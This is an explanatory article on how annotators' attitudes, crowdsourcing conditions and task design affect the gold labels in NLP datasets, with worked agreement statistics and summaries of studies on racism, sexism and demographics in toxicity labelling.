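# Annotator prejudice and ground truth in NLP datasets

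## Annotated datasets and the idea of ground truth

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds software to translate, sort, answer questions about or produce human language. Much of this software learns from examples that people have labelled. An annotator reads a text and attaches a label to it, such as "toxic" or "not toxic". A collection of texts with their labels is an annotated dataset. The single label that the dataset records as correct for a text is called the text's gold label. Researchers commonly treat gold labels as ground truth, meaning a record of the right answers.

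The idea of ground truth is uncontroversial for many labels. Nearly all readers can tell whether "president" in a news sentence means the head of a company or the head of a state. It is harder to say whether a joke about immigrants is hateful, and the answer depends partly on who is reading. An annotator with a prejudice, a negative attitude towards a social group, may see nothing wrong with the joke. If enough annotators feel the same way, the dataset records "not hateful" as the correct label, and software trained on it learns to label such jokes the same way.

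### From a post to a gold label

Suppose a research group wants a program that detects toxic language, an umbrella term for hateful, abusive or offensive text. The group cannot label every post on a neighbourhood forum, so it draws a sample of 10,000. The sample includes this invented post: "Another one of those families moving in at number 12. Lock up your bikes."

Next the researchers write instructions that define "toxic", give a few examples and settle some borderline cases. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) likens this work to content analysis, a method long used in the social sciences. Before the real labelling starts, annotators in a careful project practise and get feedback, and the researchers sometimes rewrite the definitions as a result.

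Five annotators then read the post independently. Two label it toxic because they think "those families" refers to an ethnic group and the line about bikes calls them thieves. Three label it not toxic because it contains no slur and names no group. The researchers combine the labels by majority vote, so the gold label is "not toxic". Unless they also release the annotator-level labels (each person's original answers), anyone who downloads the dataset sees only the post and its gold label, and can't tell that the vote was close.

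Finally, the group splits the dataset into, say, 8,000 posts for training and 2,000 for testing. In training, an algorithm adjusts the program until its outputs match the gold labels as closely as possible. In testing, the program labels posts it has not seen, and the researchers count how often it matches the gold labels. The gold labels therefore determine both what the program learns and how it is scored. If the post about number 12 is in the training set, the program learns to let such remarks pass, and if it is in the test set, a program that flags it is marked wrong.

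Splitting one labelled dataset into training and test sets requires only one round of labelling. Testing this way can show that a program has merely memorised its examples, but it misses any flaw that runs through all the labels, because both sets contain it. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a 2016 classifier that supposedly distinguished criminals from non-criminals by their faces with very high accuracy. The photographs of criminals were prison mugshots, and the others came from professional networking profiles. People smile in profile pictures and rarely in mugshots, so critics argued that the program had learned to detect smiles. Testing it on more photographs from the same two sources would only have confirmed the high score.

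### Measuring agreement

Researchers seldom have an independent way of checking a gold label, so they check whether the annotators agree with each other. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, a standard survey of the subject, state the assumption behind this: data are reliable if researchers can show that the people who coded them agree. The simplest measure of inter-annotator agreement is the share of items on which two annotators gave the same label. That share flatters them, since two people who label at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts the luck:

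κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of texts on which the annotators agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance if each used every label as often as they actually did but without looking at the texts. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two annotators label the same 100 posts. Both call 20 of them toxic and both call 60 not toxic. They disagree on the other 20, and each annotator calls 10 of those toxic. They agree on 80 posts, so p_o = 0.80. Each labels 30 posts toxic and 70 not toxic, so p_e = (0.30 × 0.30) + (0.70 × 0.70) = 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

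Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label is rare, as "toxic" usually is. If the two annotators agree that 1 post is toxic and 91 are harmless, and each alone calls 4 of the other 8 toxic, they agree on 92% of the posts, but p_e rises to 0.905 and kappa drops to 0.16. Geiger and colleagues had the same problem with Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that allows for more than two annotators, and they advise strongly against relying on it for imbalanced data like theirs.

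Researchers can produce gold labels even when agreement is low. Haber and colleagues (2023) had three annotators from a mostly Indonesian group judge whether each of 15,000 comments contained an online attack. All three agreed on 49.4% of the comments, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several annotators, was 0.314. Three people choosing between two labels always produce a majority, so every comment could still get a gold label.

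High agreement does not prove that the labels are right. Five annotators who all dislike the same family could agree perfectly on texts about it, and a majority vote would preserve their shared view. Researchers also check annotators' answers against items whose labels are already fixed. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, object that both checks assume a single correct answer for each text, which is doubtful for hate speech.

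### Error, bias, prejudice and opinion

When two annotators disagree about the post, one of them may have meant to click "toxic" and hit the wrong button. This is random error, which has no consistent direction. The disagreement may also be a defensible difference of opinion. One annotator may take "those families" to mean an ethnic group while the other takes it to mean households with rowdy teenagers, and the wording allows both readings. NLP researchers call such differences human label variation.

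*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to separate annotation errors from legitimate disagreement. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs according to whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if none of the people who had given it still accepted their own reason. In one pair, the first sentence put the price of a newspaper insert at "5 or 6 cents" and the second said it could cost as much as $5. One annotator had misread the cents as dollars and later rejected the label, as did everyone else. Such errors appeared in 188 of the 500 pairs. The share is probably lower in ordinary datasets, because the researchers drew these pairs from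 a collection known for disagreement. After the errors were removed, pairs still had 1.5 different labels on average.

The method finds mistakes that annotators are willing to take back. An annotator who chose a label out of prejudice would presumably stand by it a month later, so the label would pass as a legitimate difference of opinion.

Annotator bias is a systematic tendency to label some items differently from other annotators. Suppose an annotator marks 20 out of 100 insults against migrants as toxic, while her four colleagues mark about 60, and she matches them on insults against everyone else. This bias can be measured from the annotator-level labels, but they don't show what caused it. The cause may be prejudice against migrants, but she may also hold strong views on free speech, have missed some slang, or have read the instructions more narrowly than the others did. Because the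 labels look the same in each case, attributing the bias to prejudice requires other evidence, such as a questionnaire on her attitudes. A prejudiced annotator may also show no bias in her labels if she follows tight instructions.

Bias also has to be measured against a standard. In the example, the standard is the four colleagues, so the fifth annotator would look biased even if the four were the unusual ones. *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow et al., 2008) used expert labels as the standard. It measured how each worker's answers differed from the experts' on a sample of items, then weighted that worker's votes accordingly. A worker who answered at random got a weight of zero, and one who was usually wrong got a negative weight, so that a "yes" from that worker counted towards "no". Accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points on one task and 3.4 on another. The correction works without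 a theory of why workers err, but it pulls everyone towards the experts and would reproduce any bias the experts shared.

### How crowds came to do the labelling

Snow and colleagues are better known for helping bring crowdsourcing into NLP. Until then, large datasets mostly depended on trained experts, who were slow and expensive. Amazon's Mechanical Turk is an online labour market where a "requester" posts small tasks at a fixed price and anonymous account holders pick the ones they want. Snow and colleagues used it to collect 21,690 labels across five language tasks for $25.82. These included 7,000 ratings of the emotions in news headlines, which cost $2.

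The workers' labels were also good. On the headlines, the averaged ratings of four workers agreed with the experts about as well as a single expert did, although for fear even ten workers fell slightly short. In 177 passages containing the word "president", the workers' majority label differed from the experts' gold label only once, and there the gold label was wrong because it identified the president of Egypt as the head of a company. These results gave reasonable support for using crowd labels on tasks where a competent reader can find the answer. The five tasks did not include hate speech, but researchers later used the same method to label it.

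Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021), in *Whose Ground Truth?*, reviewed what was known about crowd workers. Research from 2015 had found that they did 18 minutes of unpaid work, much of it looking for tasks, for every paid hour. About 94% had done work that was rejected or unpaid, and requesters could keep the data regardless. These conditions also matter for the labels. Workers tend to respond to unclear instructions by guessing what the requester wants instead of asking. A label on the post about number 12 might then record an annotator's guess at what a researcher would think of it.

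Similar complaints come from people who label data for technology companies through contractors. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union Communications Workers of America with the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 such workers in the United States. Their median pay was $15 an hour, and 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. More than half of those working to a time estimate felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. The union has an interest in these findings, and the sample is small, but hurried and untrained annotators are an obvious source of random error.

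Crowdsourcing supplied the labels for 46.7% of annotation tasks in NLP research papers in 2018–2021 but only 25.0% in 2022–2025, according to *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). Students, hired assistants and subject experts have taken over much of the work, although papers on subjective matters such as hate speech still use crowds more than other papers do. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees working in the better-paid part of commercial AI training.

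### What datasets disclose about their annotators

Crowd platforms treat workers as interchangeable, and requesters usually select them by their record of accepted work, without asking about their background. But the pool of workers on a platform rarely represents society as a whole, and people from different communities can read the same post differently. A majority vote then turns the views of whoever was in the pool into a single "ground truth". Denton and colleagues recommend that developers consider publishing summary statistics on who the annotators were, along with each annotator's answers and the gold label.

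*Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger et al., 2019) examined a random sample of machine-learning papers from 2013 to 2018, across many disciplines. In 45 of them, the researchers had produced their own labels. Readers could not find out who had done the labelling in 42% of those papers, or whether anyone had been paid in 69%. This is partly habit. Textbooks tend to start from a finished dataset, and researchers often compare their programs on the same public one, so the making of the gold standard is, in the paper's words, "routinely black-boxed". Annotators' anonymous accounts also make it harder to ask who they are, and privacy is a legitimate reason not to publish everything.

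Kunilovskaya and colleagues give the best account of what has happened since. They used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers at the main NLP venues. They first checked that the model agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other.

| Share of annotation tasks | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable guidelines released | 20.1% | 39.8% |
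| Annotator training described | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Compensation not reported | 62.5% | 36.7% |
| Annotators' age reported | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Annotators' gender reported | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Annotators' political orientation reported | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Reporting has clearly improved, especially on procedure and pay, but much less on the annotators themselves. Only 14 of 1,901 tasks (0.7%) reported annotators' political orientation. Reporting of education appears to have risen from 22.2% to 47.0%, but the coding rules counted education as reported whenever a paper called its annotators experts, which papers did increasingly often. Papers on subjective and social language, where an annotator's background matters most, were not systematically better documented than the rest. The improvement also slowed after 2022, when the field introduced a responsible research checklist that includes questions about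 annotation.

Companies that build large language models now disclose less about their annotators than they once did. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) audited the public documentation for six model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites that audit for the finding that after 2022 the major models came with almost no information about annotators' backgrounds or training.

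## How an annotator's attitudes change the labels

Because labels alone don't reveal prejudice, researchers who study its effects have to collect new labels and give the same annotators a questionnaire about their attitudes.

An annotator who is prejudiced against a group may overlook hostility towards it and may also take offence at harmless posts by its members and label them toxic. Counting how many posts each annotator flags could miss the problem entirely, because the two kinds of error partly cancel out. Researchers therefore have to look separately at posts that attack the group and posts that sound as if its members wrote them.

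### Racist beliefs and anti-Black posts

In the first of two studies in *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States rated the same 15 posts. Five expressed prejudice against Black people without slurs or swearing, for example "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". Five were ordinary posts in African American English (AAE), a set of rule-governed varieties of English common among, but not limited to, Black Americans. The other five contained swear words but did not attack anyone, such as a complaint about mosquito bites.

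Participants rated how offensive each post was to them, how offensive it could be to anyone, and how racist it was. The researchers averaged the two offensiveness answers into one score. They wanted personal impressions, so they did not define "offensive" or "racist" for participants.

Participants then answered questions about seven attitudes. The questions about racist beliefs came from the Modern Racism Scale, which the psychologist John McConahay published in 1986. Respondents rate their agreement with five statements on a five-point scale, for instance that discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States, or that minorities are too demanding in their push for equal rights. One statement is scored in reverse, so agreeing that minorities' anger is easy to understand lowers the score. None of the statements mentions inferiority or dislike. The scale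 measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities' demands, and someone could agree with parts of it out of political conviction, without ill will towards anyone.

The table gives the correlations between participants' attitudes and their average ratings for each kind of post. A dash means the study found no significant association.

| Attitude or leaning | Anti-Black posts: offensive | Anti-Black posts: racist | AAE posts: racist | Vulgar posts: offensive |
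|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 | – | – |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |
| Belief in "correct" English | −0.15 | −0.17 | – | 0.11 |

Racist beliefs were the best predictor of how people rated the anti-Black posts. The correlation was −0.57, so a participant one standard deviation above average on the racist beliefs scale tended to rate the posts' racism 0.57 standard deviations below average. The scale accounts for about a third of the variation in the racism ratings, which is a lot for five questions. However, most participants scored near the bottom of the scale, so the result depends heavily on a minority with higher scores.

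The annotator's race mattered much less. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, while white participants rated them 3.59, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. The two groups did not differ significantly on the racism question.

The first study's fifteen hand-picked posts are a narrow basis for conclusions about datasets. The second study was closer to ordinary annotation. In it, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing collections, and each post got six ratings, two each from white conservatives, white liberals and Black annotators. To save time, the researchers asked only one question per attitude. Annotators with higher racist-beliefs scores again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist. The coefficients, −0.13 and −0.19, are smaller than the correlations in the first study, but they come from a different statistical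 model, and ratings of single posts and one-question measures are both noisier than averages.

### Ratings of African American English

The evidence that prejudiced annotators see offence in harmless speech is much weaker. In the first study, racist beliefs had a correlation of 0.089 with ratings of AAE posts as racist, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation, and no significant association with how offensive participants found the posts. In the second study, racist beliefs had a borderline association with offensiveness ratings and none with racism ratings. Sap and colleagues present the findings on anti-Black posts and AAE together in their abstract, but only the one on anti-Black posts is strong and consistent across the two studies.

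Political leaning predicted the AAE ratings somewhat better. Conservatives in the second study rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist, with coefficients of 0.14 and 0.21. The coefficient for racism ratings rose to 0.47 when posts contained a reclaimed form of a slur that some Black speakers use among themselves. Some of those raters may simply have believed that nobody should write the word.

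Sap and colleagues suggest that annotators called posts in AAE racist because they associated the dialect with Black people and treated the mere presence of race as racism.

The researchers had also expected white annotators to find African American English (AAE) more offensive than Black annotators did. The difference was 0.14 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. They point out that Black Americans vary in how they see AAE and that more people who aren't Black now use it online. But the first study had only about 83 Black participants, so the estimate is imprecise. A 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −0.1 to 0.4, so the true difference could be as large as the 0.3 found for anti-Black posts.

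People with high racist-beliefs scores rated AAE posts and swearing no lower than other people did. If they were just hard to offend, they would have given lower ratings to everything. The AAE result, though weak, therefore helps to rule out that explanation for their ratings of anti-Black posts.

Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with scores from the then-current version of Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. For anti-Black posts, the detector's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. The difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). For AAE posts, the detector's scores were closer to the ratings of women than of men, and closer to those of people who believed strongly in correct English.

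The researchers call this a pilot study, and both correlations for anti-Black posts are low. The detector may also have resembled the high scorers for reasons unrelated to its annotators' attitudes, since software that relies on slurs and swear words will miss politely worded racism whoever labelled its training data.

### Why the correlations do not establish a cause

People's attitudes tend to be correlated with one another. In the first study, racist beliefs correlated at 0.70 with conservative politics and at −0.71 with the belief that hate speech does harm. A participant who gave an anti-Black post a low rating may have done so because of prejudice or a political outlook correlated with it.

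The published correlations allow a rough check. Let x stand for racist beliefs, y for ratings of anti-Black posts as racist, and z for conservative politics. The partial correlation between x and y, meaning the correlation that remains when z is held constant, is:

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

Racist beliefs correlate with the ratings at −0.57 and with conservative politics at 0.70, and conservative politics correlates with the ratings at −0.44. When politics is held constant, the correlation between racist beliefs and the ratings is about −0.41. When racist beliefs are held constant, the correlation between politics and the ratings shrinks from −0.44 to about −0.06. So conservatives rated the posts as less racist almost entirely because, on average, they scored higher on racist beliefs. Conservatives with low scores rated the posts much as liberals with low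 scores did. When the belief that hate speech does harm is held constant instead, the correlation between racist beliefs and the ratings is about −0.33.

Politics is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but scores on the scale could still reflect something the questionnaire left out, such as knowledge of the history of racism. A clean experiment would require randomly assigning racist beliefs to annotators, which is impossible.

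The order of the questions is another complication. Participants rated the posts before answering the attitude questions, so someone who had just dismissed five anti-Black posts as harmless may have given questionnaire answers that matched those ratings. But asking about attitudes first can make people self-conscious about their labels.

The posts also overlap with the questionnaire. One of the five posts says that anti-Black racism isn't a big deal, and the questionnaire includes an item on whether discrimination is no longer a problem. Someone who agrees with that item is unlikely to be shocked by the post. Part of the correlation may therefore arise simply because people don't see anything wrong with statements they believe, rather than because they are hostile.

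### Agreement and apparent neutrality

*LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* (Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, 2018) describes a task that isolates the effect of annotators' attitudes on their labels. It covers ten controversial topics, including abortion, capital punishment and feminism, with four opinionated statements on each, two per side, taken from Wikipedia or ideological books. Using guidelines and several examples, crowd workers first label each statement "biased" or "neutral" according to its wording, or answer that they don't know. They then say how far they agree with a main statement on the topic, such as that abortion should be legal.

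The prediction is that people will call a statement neutral if they agree with it. For example, a worker who wants abortion banned would be more likely to call a sentence neutral if it describes abortion as the murder of a baby.

Including statements from both sides makes the results easier to interpret. A strict worker may mark all four statements biased and a lenient one may mark all four neutral, but neither pattern favours a side. If a worker marks only the two statements against abortion as biased, and also says that abortion should be legal, the likely explanation is that the worker's opinion affected the labels. The workers are also supposed to follow guidelines, and one who calls loaded wording neutral because it seems true has broken them. Sap and colleagues, by contrast, asked for impressions, so a participant who found an anti-Black post inoffensive was answering the question as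 asked.

Hube and colleagues published their results in 2019, along with tests of ways to reduce the bias. According to the summary in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023), workers with strong opinions, even experienced ones, gave biased labels. Experience on a platform evidently doesn't teach people to separate how a claim is worded from whether they believe it.

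Annotators' judgments of bias probably depend on more than whether they agree with a sentence. Hube and colleagues cite an earlier study by Yano, Resnik and Smith, in which crowd workers judged the political bias of sentences. Conservative workers saw more bias than moderates did in both very conservative and very liberal sentences. If people simply overlooked bias on their own side, conservatives should have seen less of it in the conservative sentences. Perhaps people who care about politics are quicker to notice loaded language in general.

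### Sexist attitudes and hate speech against women

Hettiachchi and colleagues asked whether sexist annotators label misogynistic tweets differently. They collected tweets directed at seven authors, journalists and activists who had agreed to take part. Two of the researchers labelled the tweets, and a specialist in anti-discrimination and media law decided the final labels. The test set contained 50 tweets that were hateful and 90 that were not. 109 Mechanical Turk workers each judged 15 tweets as hate speech or not, and sorted another 15 into five types of hate speech or "not hate speech".

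The workers also filled in the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, which measures hostile sexism (open antagonism towards women) and benevolent sexism (the belief that women have special feminine virtues and need protection). Benevolent sexism sounds friendly, so it fits poorly with the usual idea of prejudice as a negative attitude.

Workers high in hostile sexism did not miss more of the misogyny, although the results on racism suggested they would. Hostile sexism had a correlation of only 0.13 with the share of tweets that a worker tagged as hateful, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 109 people, and the expected correlation was negative. Benevolent sexism correlated much more strongly with that share, at 0.48, and correlated at −0.47 with accuracy, meaning agreement with the expert labels. Annotators who thought women needed protecting apparently tagged tweets as hateful that the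 experts did not.

The accuracy figures need careful interpretation because most of the tweets were not hateful. A worker who tagged nothing would have agreed with the experts about 64% of the time. In the first round, left-leaning workers averaged 70%, right-leaning workers 63% and centrists 58%, so only the left-leaning group did better than a worker who tagged nothing. False alarms were easier to make than misses, so workers who tagged freely were likely to score badly. Left-leaning workers tagged 29% of the tweets and right-leaning workers 42%, compared with 36% for the experts.

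Careless workers may also explain some of the pattern. Someone clicking at random would tag about half of the tweets, more than the average worker did in the first round, and would score near the middle of the sexism scales. If most attentive people score below the middle, random clicking alone would make sexism and over-tagging appear correlated. Hettiachchi and colleagues removed nine workers who failed attention checks, but such checks don't catch every careless worker.

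Workers who scored higher on moral integrity, the desire to make one's actions match one's principles, agreed less with the experts. This correlation (−0.61) was the strongest in the study, exceeding those for both kinds of sexism. The researchers argue that workers must put their own values aside to follow someone else's definition of hate speech, and that principled people find this harder.

Interviews with nine other workers, who shared their screens and explained their decisions as they labelled, lend this some support. Several held strong views on free speech and wanted clear evidence of hatred before they would tag anything. One man, by contrast, tagged tweets that might make somebody uncomfortable. Another admitted that he might choose "not hate speech" on a day when he was fed up with how sensitive everyone was. A woman had learned from earlier tasks to expect "true" hate speech to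 contain some call to violence, and she applied that rule here too.

Most of them nevertheless said they put the instructions ahead of their opinions, because requesters can refuse to pay. One said, "I'm gonna do what my overlord's telling me to". An older man with a long record on the platform felt secure enough to apply his own judgment, and assumed this was part of what requesters were paying for. Another worker said he would follow the instructions' definition of hate speech if they gave one, and otherwise use his own. Nine interviews can't show how common these habits are, and workers may exaggerate their obedience when talking to a researcher. But the interviews do suggest why the same attitude might have a large effect in one dataset and hardly any in another.

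### How much demographic groups explain

Few projects ask annotators whether they are racist or sexist. Age, gender, race and education are easier to collect, and many researchers have looked for differences in labels between demographic groups.

In *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020) used comments from Wikipedia discussions that crowd workers had labelled for personal attacks. They took comments that at least six men and six women had labelled, trained 20 classifiers on the men's combined labels and 20 on the women's, and compared their performance on the same test comments. They repeated this for age, education and first language. Gender made no detectable difference (p = 0.83), but the other three did. For example, on a test set labelled by both language groups, classifiers trained on native English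 speakers' labels had an average F1 score of 0.82, compared with 0.76 for those trained on non-native speakers' labels. F1 combines the share of attacks that a classifier finds with the share of the comments it flags that are attacks, and a perfect score is 1.

The language gap may have nothing to do with attitudes, since people miss insults in a language they know less well. The very small p-values for age and education (below one in a million) are also weaker evidence than they seem. Al Kuwatly and colleagues got them by training 20 classifiers per group on labels for the same comments, and training more classifiers would have lowered the p-values further without adding any annotators.

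For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) recruited 262 people to match the US population in sex, age and race, and had each rate the offensiveness of about 50 Reddit comments on a five-point scale. Black participants rated the same comments about 0.29 points higher than white participants did, and people aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 points higher than the youngest group did. Ratings did not differ significantly between men and women or between education levels. In a separate task, Black participants rated emails as more polite than other groups did, so they don't seem to be harsher judges in general.

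These estimates are less certain than the reported significance levels suggest. The statistical model allows for some comments being more offensive than others, but the paper describes no such allowance for some annotators being stricter than others. Fifty ratings from one strict person then count almost like ratings from fifty people. The standard correction multiplies the variance of an estimate by:

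1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of ratings per annotator and ρ is the share of the remaining variation that comes from differences between annotators. If ρ is 0.2, then with m = 50 the multiplier is 10.8, so the standard errors should be about 3.3 times as large. The difference between Black and Asian participants, reported as 0.18 points with a standard error of 0.045, would no longer be statistically significant. The true ρ may be lower, but annotators who rate offensiveness usually differ in strictness.

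Pei and Jurgens also found that white participants' average ratings correlated more strongly with the dataset's original scores (0.66) than Black participants' did (about 0.4). They infer that white people probably did most of the original labelling. That is plausible, but the study had far fewer Black participants, and an average over fewer ratings is noisier, which by itself lowers the correlation.

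*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) points out that an annotator whose labels are far from the average isn't necessarily prejudiced. For example, a Black annotator who rates an anti-Black comment as much more offensive than a mostly white group does on average may have understood the comment better.

The findings on gender are mixed, and they do not support a general rule that women label more strictly than men. Besides the null results from Al Kuwatly and colleagues and from Pei and Jurgens, Hettiachchi and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between men and women, although women tagged more tweets in the first round. They also cite a German study by Wojatzki and colleagues in which 40 men and 40 women judged 400 assertions about women in much the same way. But women in the first study by Sap and colleagues rated anti-Black posts about 0.3 standard deviations more offensive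 than men did, and a 2017 study by Binns and colleagues found that men and women labelled offensive comments differently.

The data from Sap and colleagues also suggest that once annotators' racist beliefs are known, their race adds little information about how offensive they will find anti-Black posts. The gap between Black and white participants in these ratings, expressed as a correlation, is about 0.10. Black participants scored lower on racist beliefs (a correlation of −0.19), and racist beliefs correlated with the ratings at −0.51. Multiplying the two gives 0.10, so the difference in beliefs is large enough to account for the whole gap. For gender, the correlation is 0.16, and about two-thirds of it remains after the same adjustment. These are rough estimates from published summaries, and they don't make race irrelevant, because being Black in America presumably affects what a person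 believes about discrimination.

Even a real difference between groups is weak evidence about any one member. Social scientists use the term "ecological fallacy" for inferring an individual's behavior from their group's average. If the ratings follow roughly bell-shaped curves, a gap of 0.3 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen Black participant would rate the anti-Black posts as more offensive than a randomly chosen white participant would about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. Attitudes predict ratings somewhat better. Of two random participants, the one with the higher racist-beliefs score would give the lower offensiveness rating about 67% of the time.

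Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether group membership helps a model predict individual annotators' labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 annotators in the United States. Their basic model processed each comment with a language model shared by all annotators, then with a separate output layer for each annotator, trained on that person's labels. A second version added a layer for each demographic group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34, shared by all its members. A third version had the same layers but assigned annotators to groups at random, to check that any improvement came from the demographic information and not just from a bigger model.

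The group layers did not help. For women's labels, the basic model scored 62.2 out of 100, the version with real gender groups 62.3 and the version with random groups 62.4. For men's labels, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. Grouping annotators by age, education or sexual orientation made no significant difference either.

This doesn't contradict the studies that found group differences, because the basic model was already trained on about 17 of each annotator's own labels. Once a model has learned how a particular woman labels comments, adding her gender doesn't improve its predictions, though it might if the model had none of her earlier labels. Orlikowski and colleagues also tested each attribute separately, so they could have missed effects specific to, for example, older Black women, and their dataset covered toxicity in general.

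An annotator's group may matter more when the text is about that group. Goyal and colleagues found that LGBTQ annotators, among others, tended to rate attacks on their own group as more toxic than other people did. Orlikowski and colleagues cite this research and expect group layers to be more useful on such text.

Hettiachchi and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which Salminen and colleagues had crowd workers from 50 countries rate how hateful social media comments were. The average ratings differed significantly between countries, but ratings varied more between individuals than between countries. Researchers who recruited one annotator from each of several countries would therefore have trouble telling national differences from personal ones.

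## How task design lets attitudes into the data

When the instructions don't define hate speech, an annotator may use his own definition, as one worker interviewed by Hettiachchi and colleagues did. Such an annotator may label the same tweet differently in two tasks. Researchers test for this by randomly assigning annotators to different versions of a task. Each group then has roughly the same mix of attitudes, so a difference in their labels that is too large to be chance must come from the task.

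Few of these experiments also measured the annotators' attitudes. They show how much task design can change the labels, but most don't show whether those changes let prejudice into the data.

### Questions and screens

Survey researchers have known for decades that small changes in wording alter people's answers. For example, asking whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television gets different results from asking whether it should "allow" them. Questions about opinions are more sensitive to wording than questions about facts, so labels such as "offensive" are probably sensitive to how the annotation question is worded.

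The layout of the questions matters too. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 US crowd workers label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Everyone read the same definitions, and only the arrangement of the questions differed.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
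| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The fourth layout produced a quarter more hate speech labels than the first, from the same tweets. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets. If differences between annotators again account for a fifth of the variation, the standard error of each hate speech comparison is about 2.2 percentage points. The 6.7-point gap between the first and fourth layouts would still be too large to attribute to chance. The 1.4-point gap between the second and third could be due to chance, although Kern and colleagues report it as significant.

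A likely explanation is that annotators save effort. With both boxes on one screen, an annotator can tick "offensive" for a nasty tweet and move on without considering hate speech separately. In the fourth layout, the first round asked only about hate speech, so an annotator who disliked a tweet could express that only by labelling it hate speech. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is the most common design in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks.

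A tweet full of slurs would probably get the same label in any layout. The labels that changed were presumably on borderline tweets, where an annotator's attitudes also have the most influence.

### Definitions

An obvious way to limit personal judgment is to define the label. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, tested this with 20 German tweets about the refugee crisis. They showed 25 participants Twitter's rule against hateful conduct, at the start and above every tweet, and gave another 31 no definition. Both groups judged whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it and how offensive it was.

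Participants who saw the definition wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% for those who did not see it. Those who saw it gave different answers to the questions about hate speech and banning in only 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues infer that these participants partly aligned their own opinions with the definition. The participants may also have taken the question about banning to be about Twitter's policy, since the definition was a list of things users "may not" do.

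Showing people the definition did not consistently raise their agreement. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the groups and questions, far below the 0.80 that Krippendorff recommends. Even six researchers who knew the published definitions of hate speech had reached only 0.38 on the larger collection of tweets.

Twitter's rule prohibited users from directly attacking people because of characteristics such as ethnicity or religion, but it didn't specify what counts as an attack. Ross and colleagues give the example "the refugees will live off our money". An annotator who believes this may see it as a statement of fact, while another sees an attack on refugees, and both can say they followed the rule. The researchers asked participants for their views on refugees but did not publish an analysis of whether those views predicted the labels.

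Some researchers conclude that annotators need more detailed instructions, though a project must also choose whether annotators should apply a set rule or give their own opinions. Instructions can also supply context. For example, annotators call fewer tweets toxic when told to consider the writer's dialect.

### Worked examples

Instructions usually include examples, and annotators may learn more from these than from the definition. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets, mostly collections of questions that crowd workers had written to test language software. For each dataset, it identified the most common word pattern among the examples in the instructions. On average, that pattern appeared in 73% of the examples and about 61% of the items the workers then wrote.

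This could be the natural way to write such questions, since people who want to know a duration tend to ask "how long". To test this, Parmar and colleagues had ten NLP graduate students write questions with and without examples to follow. With examples, 68% of the questions about duration used "how long", compared with 38% without. In a second task, 32% of the questions used "What is the name" with examples, compared with 8% without. The sample is very small, but both differences are large.

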